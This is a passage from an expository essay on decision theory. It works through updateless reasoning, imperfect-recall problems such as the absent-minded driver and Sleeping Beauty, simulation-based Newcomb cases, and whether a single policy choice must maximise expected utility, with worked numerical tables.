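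Because she would pay for such a contract, she would also have a reason to start following UDT before the toss. This seems to count against every kind of partial updating. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that followers of UDT would want to keep following it, and that an agent with a poor prior might well want to stop. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility, including those using some versions of UDT, keep their properties over time.

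Demski's best argument for some updating concerns people who don't know which prior they endorse. Suppose a person wants a machine to follow UDT on her behalf and has narrowed her prior down to two candidates. A policy based on an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic according to one of them. She would want the machine to find out which prior was really hers and use it, rather than keep using the mixture. The same reasoning applies to her own choices if she is unsure which prior to trust. But she would have to choose a prior using what she knows now, including facts that UDT would then have her set aside.

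## Adding up over copies, simulations and forgotten choices

The prior matters so much in counterfactual mugging because paying helps only in a branch that the agent has ruled out. In other problems, an agent carries out one decision in several places, and for all she knows, all of them are real. She can then add up its effects across those places without counting anything she knows did not happen.

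### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the standard example. A driver on a motorway will come to an intersection where she can leave or continue. If she continues, she will come to a second one that looks exactly the same. Leaving at the first has a payoff of 0, leaving at the second 4, and driving past both 1. She knows all this, but at an intersection she cannot remember whether she has already passed one, so she can't follow the plan of continuing at the first and leaving at the second.

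If she always leaves she gets 0, and if she always continues she gets 1. She can do better by choosing at random. If she continues with probability p at each intersection, her average payoff is

p × (1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Suppose she planned always to continue. When she reaches an intersection, she thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, more than the 1 she expects from continuing. She now wants to abandon her plan, which is puzzling because she has learned nothing unexpected and her desires haven't changed. But if she is someone who leaves whenever she reasons this way, she must be at the first intersection, where leaving is worth 0.

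A more careful causal calculation removes the conflict. Suppose she expects to continue with probability p at the other intersection, whatever she does at this one. Every drive reaches the first intersection and a fraction p reach the second, so she gives the two intersections weights of 1 and p.

| | Weight | Payoff from continuing | Payoff from leaving | Weighted gain from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
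| First intersection | 1 | 4 × (1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p | 0 | 4 − 3p |
| Second intersection | p | 1 | 4 | −3p |

The weighted gains add up to 4 − 6p. Dividing the weights by 1 + p would turn them into credences without changing the sign of the total. Continuing is better if p is below 2/3, leaving is better if p is above it, and at p = 2/3 she has no reason to change. At that value, her credence that she is at the first intersection is 0.6. Continuing gains her 2 there and loses her 3 at the second, so her expected gain from continuing is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.

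The sum 4 − 6p is also the slope of the policy's value, 4p − 3p². Raising p changes both choices, and for a small increase the total effect is the sum of the effects of changing each choice alone. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, also from 1997, Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry likewise conclude that planning and acting involve different considerations but do not conflict.

The earlier standpoint is easier to accept here than in counterfactual mugging, because a driver at an intersection cannot rule out any of the three routes included in the average. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out that her two choices are correlated only because her memory is imperfect.

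### Sleeping Beauty and the beliefs each theory needs

Choosing the driver's weights means answering a disputed question about self-locating belief, which is belief about where or when one is. The best-known example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. "Halfers" say that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because she knew she would wake either way. "Thirders" say it should be 1/3, because on average only a third of wakings happen after heads.

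The driver who weights her intersections by 1 and p is reasoning like a thirder, since these are the numbers of times she expects to reach each one. A halfer would divide the probability of each complete route evenly among the intersections on that route.

Whether a belief leads to good choices depends on the decision theory used with it. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can buy a ticket that pays $30 if the coin landed tails. If she buys every time for x dollars, she loses x after heads and gains 2 × (30 − x) after tails. Calculated before the experiment, the expected value of this policy is positive if x is below 20. The table shows the highest price she would pay at a waking under each combination of belief and decision theory, along with the driver's results.

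| | Highest ticket price | Driver's probability of continuing | Driver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | $20 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| EDT with halving | $20 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| EDT with thirding | $24 | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| CDT with halving | $15 | 0.74 | 1.32 |

A thirder who follows CDT treats each ticket as a separate bet with a 2/3 chance of winning, so it is worth $20 to her. A halfer who follows EDT gives tails a probability of only 1/2, but she expects to buy two tickets if the coin landed tails, so she reaches the same price. A thirder who follows EDT counts the second waking twice, once in her credence and once in her winnings. She would pay up to $24 per ticket, and at that price she would lose an average of $6 per experiment.

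The driver can make the same mistake. If she uses thirding and assumes that the probability she chooses now will apply at any later intersection, she will conclude that she should leave with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate this figure in their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). Her reasoning counts the second intersection twice, as the future of a driver at the first and as the present of a driver at the second.

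In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer says that a natural way to try to settle the dispute between halfers and thirders is to see which credences lead to reasonable decisions. The ticket alone cannot settle it, because each credence leads to the right price when combined with a suitable decision theory.

The same double counting can occur with copies of a person. In an example from the *SUDT* post, a predictor makes a million copies of an agent and tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. After heads, every copy wakes in a green room. After tails, one wakes in a green room and the rest in red ones. Copies in green rooms must choose H or T, and humanity survives only if their choice matches the coin. The policy of choosing T saves humanity with probability 0.999. But a thirder who wakes in a green room gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour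 of heads, which makes H look far better.

One commenter objected that the argument for H leaves out how little responsibility each copy has. This objection becomes exact if, after heads, the predictor uses the answer of one randomly chosen copy. A copy's answer then has a one in a million chance of counting after heads and is certain to count after tails. Multiplying the odds by these chances gives 0.001 for H against 1 for T, so a causalist who is a thirder also chooses T. An evidentialist who is a halfer also chooses T, because some copy sees a green room either way, so her credence in heads stays at 0.001.

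### When a fixed point is not the best policy

A policy is a fixed point if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to change her choice at the place where she is. Under CDT, this is the same as being ratifiable. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, set out how fixed points are related to the best policy, drawing on results by Piccione and Rubinstein and by Oesterheld and Conitzer:

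- The best policy is always a fixed point of EDT with halving.
- Every fixed point of EDT with halving is also a fixed point of CDT with thirding.

Neither statement is true in reverse. In one of their games, the agent chooses L, C or R, possibly twice without knowing which time it is, and may later choose X or Y. If each small letter stands for the probability of the corresponding choice, the value of a policy is

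5 × l × r × x + r × y.

| Policy | Value | Fixed point of CDT? | Fixed point of EDT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C, then X | 0 | Yes | No |
| Always R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| L or R with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

An agent who expects always to choose C gains nothing by changing one choice, because she needs both an L and an R to get the 5. CDT therefore gives her no reason to change. EDT does, because she expects to use any new probabilities both times, and an even mixture of L and R is worth 1.25. But EDT gives her no reason to leave the second policy. If she keeps Y, mixing L and R lowers her value to 0.5, and if she keeps R, switching to X lowers it to 0. To do better, she would have to change both parts of the policy at once, but she chooses them at different places.

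The driver has only one kind of choice, so EDT with halving picks her best policy. CDT with thirding also finds it, because the value of her policy has a single peak. In general, though, CDT with thirding guarantees only that no small change to the policy would have a first-order benefit. An agent can therefore get stuck at a policy that is only locally best, or even at one that changing several choices together would improve.

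CDT may still be the more practical theory to compute with. Finding the best policy belongs to a class of computationally difficult problems called NP-hard, while *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) treats CDT's fixed points as especially suitable for optimisation algorithms. Imperfect recall also arises in practice. Tewolde and colleagues mention a driving assistant that may not store information about the human driver, and software that must act separately on many phones. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that such systems should judge each act by its effect on expected utility as calculated before the game. That is a reasonable aim for a designer, but someone who rejects the pre-game standpoint for her own choices needs the argument made from the position of a driver already at the intersection.

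### When the participant might be the simulation

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might work by simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is good enough, it is a conscious being who faces what seems to be the same choice, and the participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Neal notes that Lewis described making a replica of someone as an ideal way to predict her, apparently without considering that she might be the replica.

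This gives a causalist a reason to take one box. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. At even credence, taking one box is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

One-boxing is better whenever her credence that she is the simulation is above 1 in 1,001. If the predictor is perfect, a policy of one-boxing yields $999,000 more than a policy of two-boxing. This is twice the average gain of $499,500 from a single choice to one-box, because she and the simulation both make the choice.

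The argument also works for less accurate predictors. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor that is right 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a coin, fills the opaque box at random after heads, and simulates the participant after tails. As in Sleeping Beauty, there is one chooser after heads and there are two after tails, the participant and the simulation. A thirder's credence that she is the simulation is 1/3, so one-boxing is better by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. There are 1.5 choosers on average, and multiplying this advantage by 1.5 gives $499,000, the difference between the expected payoffs of the one-boxing policy ($750,000) and the two-boxing policy ($251,000).

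A similar argument can apply to counterfactual mugging. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent after heads and tells the simulation that the coin landed tails. An agent who hears "tails" may then be the simulation, in which case the coin really landed heads. If she thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as its expected value before the toss. CDT therefore recommends paying, and she does not have to count an outcome she has ruled out. The argument does not work in Nesov's original version if she is sure she is real.

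All these figures depend on the simulation wanting the real person to be rich. If the simulation cares only about herself, she should decide as if she were real, like the selfish agent in Bomb, and under CDT she should take both boxes. Neal finds this indifference to the real person bizarre, since the simulation has nearly the same thoughts as the real person and never knows that she is not that person. He also doubts that the indifference is coherent, because people change from minute to minute and still care about their future selves. An ordinarily selfish person might reply that she expects to become her future self, whereas the simulation will never receive the money.

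Another objection is that many predictors don't simulate anyone. If a predictor uses library records or bowling scores, the participant has no reason to doubt that she is real, and Neal recommends taking both boxes. He thinks a nearly perfect predictor is different, because a person's choice could depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks, and only a detailed simulation could predict that. He admits that one could instead say this case violates his conditions for a Newcomb problem, because the participant no longer knows that the boxes have already been filled.

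Cooper and colleagues suggest a bolder reply, that perhaps the agent should treat anything sure to match her choice as a copy of herself and give some credence to being it, even if it is only a prediction in someone's mind. This would extend the argument to many more predictors, but it is a large step, because a prediction can match a choice without containing anyone who deliberates or wonders where she is.

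### Several unreliable simulations

Neal suspects that even an excellent simulation would sometimes choose differently from the real person. A predictor might therefore run several and go by the majority. Suppose there are three, and the real person and the simulations each take one box with probability p, independently of one another. At least two simulations take one box with probability

q = 3p² × (1 − p) + p³,

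and the real person's expected winnings are $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). These are highest at p = 0.99983, where they exceed the million from always taking one box by eight cents.

The real person can collect the extra $1,000 by sometimes taking both boxes, and under the majority rule an occasional two-boxing simulation does not lose the million. The gain is tiny, but it shows that the participants should not think of themselves as one person making one choice.

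A participant can find the same p from inside. Her credence that she is real is 1/4. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has a probability of 2p × (1 − p). Taking one box is therefore better by

3/4 × 2p × (1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

This is zero at p = 0.99983. Taking both boxes is better if p rises above that value, and taking one box is better if p falls slightly below it, so she will tend to return to 0.99983.

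But always taking both boxes is a fixed point too. At p = 0, the formula gives −$250, because one simulation that changed its choice would be outvoted by the other two. A causalist who was certain that all the others would take both boxes should do the same, and the real person would leave with $1,000. If she thinks each of the others has more than about a 1 in 6,000 chance of taking one box, her best response moves her towards the better fixed point. An evidentialist who treats her own p as evidence of theirs compares whole policies and so avoids the worse fixed point.

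### Recovering the best earlier policy from CDT

Cooper and colleagues ask how widely this approach applies. They use a function F to describe anything that depends on the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a twin. If the agent performs an act with probability p, the other party performs the corresponding act with probability F(p). For the predictor that is right 75% of the time, F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5 × p. They then look for beliefs about where the agent is that would make the best earlier policy ratifiable under CDT. They judge "best" evidentially, so one-boxing counts as best even if the prediction depends on genes that nobody can now change.

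| How the other party's behaviour depends on the agent's policy | What they prove |
|---|---|
| By a rule applied to a fixed number of independent samples of her acts | Simulations can reproduce the dependence exactly, and the best policy is ratifiable |
| Differentiably, so that F has a well-defined slope everywhere | The best policy is ratifiable, with beliefs fitted to the policy she expects to follow |
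| Continuously, without jumps | Ratifiable policies in ever closer simulation models approach the best policies |
| With jumps | No acceptable theory of self-locating belief works in every case |

They also give a version for the differentiable case that does not mention simulations, called "generalised generalised thirding". Roughly, the more strongly a party's behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy, the more credence she gives to being that party.

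These results show that the best policy is among the ratifiable ones, not that a causalist will choose it. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin, Theodora, who must choose twice with no memory of the first time. Each time, Theodora behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea therefore has a credence of 6/7 that she is one of the six simulations. Three policies are ratifiable:

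| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available, and the middle one is the worst. CDT has no rule for preferring the best ratifiable policy to the others, although Dorothea could add one.

A case with poisoned wine shows why jumps cause trouble. A predictor poisons a bottle if the agent has any chance of drinking from it. Good wine has a utility of 1, poisoned wine −100 and not drinking 0, so the best policy is never to drink. But an agent who is sure she will never drink can infer the wine is safe. If she is the real person, drinking it now would give her a utility of 1, and if she is the prediction, her choice makes no difference because the real person won't drink. CDT therefore recommends drinking. This holds whenever she gives some credence to being an exact copy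 of herself and none to being in a situation that her policy makes impossible.

The results also require the agent and her simulations to randomise independently. Suppose the seller of the two $1 boxes predicts by simulating the buyer and never fills more than one box. If the simulation buys neither, the seller puts the $3 in one of them at random. A buyer who can randomise independently of her simulation should buy a box at random, for an average gain of $0.50. If her choice always matches the simulation's, she should buy nothing, but CDT still recommends buying because one of the boxes again seems to be worth at least $1.50.

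Even where the mathematics works, the beliefs can be hard to accept. Suppose the two players in a twin prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours. Each can tell from her shoes which twin she is, so an ordinary causalist defects. To make cooperation ratifiable, she has to give some credence to being the other twin, despite the colour of her shoes. Cooper and colleagues allow such beliefs because they are looking for ones that would justify good policies, but a causalist can fairly ask for some other reason to hold them.

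## Whether one policy choice must maximise expected utility

Every calculation of a best policy so far has multiplied utilities by probabilities and added up the results. Garrabrant and Nesov, who both take updateless reasoning seriously, doubt that an updateless agent has any reason to do this. In a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), Garrabrant calls the concept of expected utility maximisation "a mistake". Every argument for it that Garrabrant knows of assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds its observations rule out, but a follower of UDT still cares about those worlds.

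Nesov objects that an updateless agent makes only one choice, the choice of a policy, and everything she does later carries it out. Arguments for expected utility usually require an agent's choices to be consistent with one another. Someone with cyclic preferences, for example, makes inconsistent choices and pays three pennies to end up where she started. An updateless agent has no second choice that could be inconsistent with her first, so nothing seems to stop her from ranking policies by something other than expected utility.

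In a comment on the 2026 post, Wei Dai says that UDT came partly from doubts like these. In 2009 he pointed out that uncertainty about who or where one is does not satisfy the independence axiom, and Nesov replied that the problem extends to other kinds of uncertainty. Dai wrote up UDT two months later with this discussion in mind. He kept expected utility as a placeholder for dealing with mathematical uncertainty, and as far as he knows, nobody has found a replacement.

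In the absent-minded driver problem, uncertainty about one's location can seem to violate independence. The driver gets 0 if she always leaves, 1 if she always continues, and an average of 4/3 if she continues with probability 2/3 at each exit. Under independence, a mixture of two gambles can never be better than both of them. But her randomised policy isn't a mixture of the other two, because it gives her a 2/9 chance of getting 4, which neither of them can produce. Weighting each policy's payoffs by their probabilities still ranks all three policies correctly. The example therefore supports applying independence to whole policies instead of single acts, but it leaves open whether independence holds for policies.

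### Three ways to score the same policy

The scoring rule can change what an updateless agent should do. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging the payment after tails is still $100, but the prize after heads is Z dollars and the predictor is perfect. If the agent's policy is to refuse, she neither gains nor loses money. If her policy is to pay, she has equal chances of gaining Z dollars and losing $100.

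If her utility is proportional to money, paying is worth 0.5 × Z − 0.5 × 100, so it is better than refusing when Z is above $100.

Suppose instead that her utility is the logarithm of her final wealth and that she starts with $1,000. Paying is then better when

0.5 × log(1,000 + Z) + 0.5 × log(900) > log(1,000).

Doubling both sides and combining the logarithms gives (1,000 + Z) × 900 > 1,000,000, so Z must be above about $111.11. She is still maximising expected utility, with a utility function in which each extra dollar adds less as she gets richer.

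Buchak's theory departs from expected utility by adding a risk function, r, which turns the probability of doing better than some outcome into a weight. For a gamble with two outcomes, the value is the utility of the worse outcome plus r(probability of the better one) times the difference between them. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p² and utility is proportional to money, paying is worth

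−100 + 0.5² × (Z + 100) = 0.25 × Z − 75,

which is above zero when Z is above $300.

| Scoring rule | Lowest prize worth paying for | Verdict if the prize is $250 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, proportional to money | Just over $100 | Pay |
| Expected utility, logarithm of wealth | About $111.11 | Pay |
| Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² | Just over $300 | Refuse |

All three rules recommend paying for Nesov's original prize of $10,000, so the usual UDT verdict does not depend on this dispute.

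With r(p) = p², a policy's value equals the worse result of two independent tries, on average. The worse result is the prize only if both tosses land heads, which happens a quarter of the time, so the agent gives the prize a weight of 1/4. This differs from believing that heads has a probability of 1/4. If the predictor instead asked for money after heads and awarded the prize after tails, someone with that belief would be keener to pay, while a follower of Buchak's rule would still give the worse outcome a weight of 3/4.

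The verdict also depends on how much of her life a policy covers. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, Stuart Armstrong argued in 2009 that an agent who expects many independent gambles with limited stakes should treat them much as expected utility requires, even if she rejects independence. Suppose a follower of Buchak's rule expects 100 games of counterfactual mugging and applies the rule to her total winnings. The good and bad results tend to cancel out, so always paying is better than never paying if Z is above about $112, instead of $300. An updateless agent who chooses one policy for her whole life should score all the games together. A cautious scoring rule therefore makes less difference to her than to someone who scores each game separately, unless one game has much higher stakes than the rest.

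The 2026 post also defends another way to derive the logarithm, ergodicity economics, developed by Ole Peters and collaborators. It values a gamble by how fast it would make wealth grow if repeated over a long run. If each round multiplied an agent's wealth by 1 + Z/1,000 after heads and by 0.9 after tails, wealth would grow in the long run when 0.9 × (1 + Z/1,000) is above 1, which gives the same threshold of $111.11. But if the rounds involved fixed sums of money, the approach would value them in proportion to money and give a threshold of $100. Counterfactual mugging happens once, so the problem doesn't determine which kind of repetition to imagine.

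The post presents this approach as a way of violating independence. A commenter objected that when gains and losses are proportional to an agent's wealth, maximising growth ranks gambles exactly as maximising expected logarithmic utility does, and so satisfies independence. The post's author replied that the approach uses a different rule when gains and losses are fixed sums. Using two rules may make the agent's preferences inconsistent between the two kinds of environment, but it does not give her a reason to violate independence within either.

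Nesov's point about the single choice is also awkward for critics of expected utility. If an agent makes only one choice, showing that she doesn't maximise expected utility is as hard as forcing her to, because we can rarely tell from one choice which scoring rule she used. Someone who refuses to pay for a $250 prize may be following Buchak's rule, or she may be maximising expected utility and mind losing $100 more than she would enjoy gaining $250.

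### Hammond's theorem

A theorem of Peter Hammond's comes closest to forcing a weighted sum on an agent. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, studied rules for choosing in decision trees. A decision tree is a diagram whose branch points are choices or uncertain events, with a consequence at the end of every branch. A rule specifies which options are acceptable at each choice point, and it must always accept at least one. A plain-language summary, posted in 2026 as *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, which Hammond called very good, gives the following conditions:

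- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, whatever shape the trees have.
- Consistency: at each choice point, the rule recommends what it would recommend if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every possible finite tree with consequences of the relevant kind.
- Continuity: a small change in the chances cannot abruptly make an acceptable option unacceptable.

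Behaviour meets all four conditions if and only if it maximises expected utility. A fifth condition is that a state should not affect the agent's choice if it does not affect what she receives. Adding this condition extends the result to events without given probabilities. With some further assumptions, the agent's behaviour also reveals her credences.

An example shows how the first two conditions lead to independence. An agent receives $200 if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she can take either $40 or a 50% chance of $100. Suppose she follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² and her utility is proportional to money.

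| | Value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $40 | 40 + 0.5² × 160 = $80 | $40 |
| Take the gamble | 0.75² × 100 + 0.5² × 100 = $81.25 | 0.5² × 100 = $25 |

In the bottom row, she starts from the worst outcome, $0. She has a 75% chance of getting at least $100 and a 50% chance of getting another $100, and she squares each probability.

Before the toss, she prefers the plan of taking the gamble. Consequentialism implies that she should carry out that plan, because the tree offers the same possible consequences as a direct choice between the two plans. But consistency implies that she should take the $40, because she would choose it if the part of the tree after tails were the whole problem. She can't satisfy both principles. An expected utility maximiser never has this conflict, because the $200 after heads adds the same expected utility to both plans and so can't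 affect which is better.

An updateless agent rejects consistency. In counterfactual mugging, after the coin lands tails, all that remains is to choose between paying $100 and keeping it. She would keep the money if that choice were the whole problem, but she pays when it is part of counterfactual mugging.

*On The Independence Axiom* describes the same move as keeping "dynamic consistency" and giving up "consequentialism", the requirement that a choice depend only on what can still follow from it. The word had the same meaning in the discussion of Weatherson's coin and signal, but Hammond uses it differently. In his theorem, the requirement about what can still follow comes from the consistency condition, and an agent who sticks to the plan with the best overall consequences can satisfy the condition he calls consequentialism.

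The theorem also has limited bearing on predictor problems. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022), which gives a later version, lists three kinds of branch point in its trees: choices, lotteries with probabilities defined in advance, and uncertain events. None of these is a predictor that responds to what the agent would do on another branch. In counterfactual mugging, the outcome of the heads branch depends on the agent's choice on the tails branch, so an ordinary tree cannot represent the problem.

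Hammond's trees involve no predictor, so a follower of UDT who maximises expected utility chooses in them as if she had updated, as with Dai's urn. She therefore meets every condition there, including consistency. UDT in its usual form is updateless, yet its ranking of whole policies satisfies independence, so the 2026 post goes too far when it treats updating and independence as formally the same. But a follower of UDT can't use consistency as a reason to maximise expected utility, because she thinks she is right to violate it when a predictor is involved.

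### Sticking to a plan or planning around oneself

An agent who violates independence needs a way to handle the conflict between her plan and her later preference. If she ignores it, she can make trades that are certain to lose her money. Suppose the agent in the table starts with an arrangement that pays $200 after heads and $40 after tails. Before the toss, she would pay $1 to replace the $40 with the gamble. After tails, she would pay another $1 to get the $40 back. She ends up with $199 after heads or $38 after tails, which is $1 or $2 less than if she had refused to trade.

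She can avoid this loss in two ways without satisfying independence. One is sophisticated choice, in which she predicts what she will choose later and takes that as given when she chooses now. She sees that she would swap back after tails, so she refuses the first trade. The other is resolute choice, which McClennen developed. She pays the first dollar, and if the coin lands tails, she sticks to her plan and keeps the gamble.

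Sophisticated choice does not protect her completely. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson constructs a case that exploits people who predict their own choices. With the same figures, the agent starts with an arrangement that gives her $200 after heads and the gamble after tails. She knows that after tails someone will offer her $40 for the gamble and that she will accept, which reduces the value of her arrangement from $81.25 to $80. Before the toss, she can pay $1 to prevent the offer. She pays because this leaves her with a value of $80.25, although she could have kept the original arrangement for free by refusing the offer later, as a resolute chooser would. The 2026 post at first described sophisticated choosers as immune to exploitation, but it now includes a correction prompted by a commenter, Elliott Thornley.

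Expected utility maximisers can lose money in much the same way when a predictor is involved. Wells's evidentialist paid $2,000 not to see a light, and Oesterheld and Conitzer's causalist paid $0.20 to avoid being offered two boxes. Both satisfied independence, and each could have avoided the fee by making a different choice later. Independence is enough to prevent such losses in ordinary decision trees but not in predictor problems. Following the best policy prevents them in both settings, so long as the agent's scoring rule never ranks a policy above one that does better in every state.

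Gustafsson's case relies on a principle that he calls decision-tree separability: whether an option is rational does not depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach. A resolute chooser rejects this principle. Gustafsson examines six accounts of how someone could be resolute and finds none of them convincing. Three of his objections apply directly to the agent who keeps the gamble after tails:

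- If she still prefers the $40, she is acting against her own preference when she chooses, which seems irrational.
- If adopting the plan made her prefer the gamble, she has escaped exploitation only by giving up the preferences she was supposed to be defending.
- If she keeps the gamble because she wants to stick to her plan for its own sake, she is giving weight to a past decision after the reasons for it have gone.

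Rabinowicz takes a similar view in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). He accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute, because he thinks the rationality of an action is local, not global.

The reply in the 2026 post is that an agent can have preferences about the whole course of events. Both before and after the toss, she prefers the plan of $200 after heads and the gamble after tails to the alternative. She never changes this preference or acts against it. She also need not care about her past decision as such, since she would choose the same way if she had never made a plan. This reply is coherent, but it requires her to let the $200 affect her choice when she knows she will not receive it.

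That is the attitude of someone who pays after tails in counterfactual mugging. Anyone who finds it irrational to keep the gamble for the sake of the overall plan should also find it irrational to pay the predictor. Garrabrant says that people who accept the usual style of argument for independence should probably also accept the arguments for updating. So Gustafsson's objections may be good reasons not to be updateless, but they don't give someone who is already updateless a separate reason to maximise expected utility.

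### Being safe from exploitation is not enough

Avoiding exploitation is easy, even with some very bad decision rules. Someone with cyclic preferences could avoid every money pump by refusing all trades. Or suppose an updateless agent ranked policies by their best possible outcome and always kept to the one she chose. She would never choose a policy that was worse in every state, so nobody could inflict a certain loss on her. Yet she would agree to pay $100 after tails for a prize of $1 after heads. A critic of expected utility therefore has to explain why another rule is better, as well as show that it prevents exploitation. One commenter on the 2026 post grants that it shows how to drop independence without being exploited, but finds no good argument in it for doing so.

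A defender of expected utility also needs a positive argument. The 2026 post discusses one candidate, which Benja Fallenstein proposed in 2012. Fallenstein imagines a perfectly rational genie that chooses a complete plan on someone's behalf, covering every possible situation. Fallenstein argues that if one of an experiment's two possible results would make an act seem more attractive than it does now, and the other would make it seem no less attractive, the act should already seem more attractive. This resembles the rule that a person who knows she will be more confident of something whatever she learns should be more confident of it now.

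The 2026 post's author thinks the argument works for the genie but that research on updatelessness casts doubt on the genie as a model. This seems backwards, because choosing a complete plan in advance is just what an updateless agent does. The argument's weak point is its assumption that how acts compare after each result settles how they compare beforehand. In the coin example, taking the $40 looks better than the gamble after tails, and the choice makes no difference after heads. Yet a follower of Buchak's rule prefers the gamble before the toss, because the rule scores all the possible outcomes together. Fallenstein's principle excludes such rules from the start.

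Weatherson requires planning and doing to agree in problems where the agent has only one real choice. Suppose an agent can take a gamble if a coin lands tails. If it is rational to plan before the toss to take the gamble on tails, it must also be rational to take it once the coin has landed tails. Weatherson's reason is that "What should I do if the coin lands tails?" and "The coin has landed tails, so what should I do?" are the same question. Buchak's rule gives different answers if the agent applies it afresh after the toss, and Weatherson argues that only the risk function r(p) = p meets the requirement. Weatherson accepts that violating the requirement does not lead to a guaranteed loss, but treats the disagreement between plan and act as a fault in itself.

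This is a serious problem for people who follow Buchak's rule and update. But a follower of UDT who uses the same rule plans to take the gamble and then takes it, so her actions match her plan. The requirement leads to expected utility only if we also assume that an agent should judge her later choice by what is still possible. The UDT follower rejects that assumption for the same reason she rejects Hammond's consistency condition.

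She could still accept independence because it seems right as a claim about gambles, but Gustafsson's example of the two holidays supports only a weaker principle: a gamble gets better when one outcome improves and the other outcomes and all the probabilities stay the same. Buchak's theory satisfies that principle too, as Gustafsson acknowledges. Independence also requires the agent to rank two risky options the same way whatever happens if she gets neither, which will not be obvious to an agent who cares about her overall exposure to risk. The case for a weighted sum of utilities is therefore weaker for a single choice of policy than for a series of choices by someone who updates.

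### A couple and a job in California

Garrabrant has proposed an alternative based on the geometric mean, which is found by multiplying numbers and taking a root instead of adding them and dividing. He illustrates it with a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were their only options. But Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like much more than either city and which Alice would like about as much as Boston. They put the chance of an offer at 80%, and they will go to California if it comes. If it doesn't, they decide to move to Atlanta, because Bob already gets so much of what he wants in the 80% of cases where they go to California.

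Under Garrabrant's rule, the couple take the geometric mean of their expected utilities, which ranks plans in the same order as the product of the two. The following figures are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10. California has a utility of 2 for Alice and 10 for Bob.

| | Alice | Bob | Ordinary mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 19.68 |
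| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 5.4 | 17.6 |

The ordinary mean ranks Boston above Atlanta whether or not California is a possibility, as independence requires. The product favours Boston in the first pair of plans and Atlanta in the second. Alice and Bob act updatelessly, so if the offer does not come and someone then lets them move to Boston for a penny, they refuse and are not exploited.

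The rule can also favour leaving a choice to chance. If California were not an option, the couple would do best to roll a die and move to Atlanta only if it landed on one. Alice's expected utility would be about 2.33 and Bob's 3.5, for a product of about 8.17, compared with 8 for Boston. They would accept a small loss of utility to roll the die. That single choice can't maximise any weighted sum of their utilities, because a mixture of two cities never scores higher than the better city, and the loss lowers the mixture's score.

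Garrabrant thinks one person could treat her own different desires in the same way. But if she has only one set of desires, there is nothing to multiply, and the rule reduces to maximising expected utility. So it gives no new answer in counterfactual mugging to an agent who cares only about money and values it in one way.

The product also depends on where each person's scale has its zero. Adding 10 to all of Bob's utilities would leave his preferences between gambles unchanged, but the product for Atlanta would become 44 and the product for Boston 28, so the couple would choose Atlanta. With one utility function, shifting the scale doesn't change how expected utility ranks the options, because it adds the same amount to each. To use the geometric mean, the couple must agree on what counts as zero for each of them.

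The couple's choice also raises the question of whether a chance that came to nothing can make Bob's position fair. Ordinary cases suggest that it can. A parent with one car to give to two children might think it fairer to toss a coin than simply to choose. Once the coin has landed, a parent who considered only what was still possible would have the same reason to toss it again, and would never hand over the car. The parent stops after one toss because the losing child had an equal chance. (A defender of independence could redescribe the outcomes here, as with the Allais choices.)

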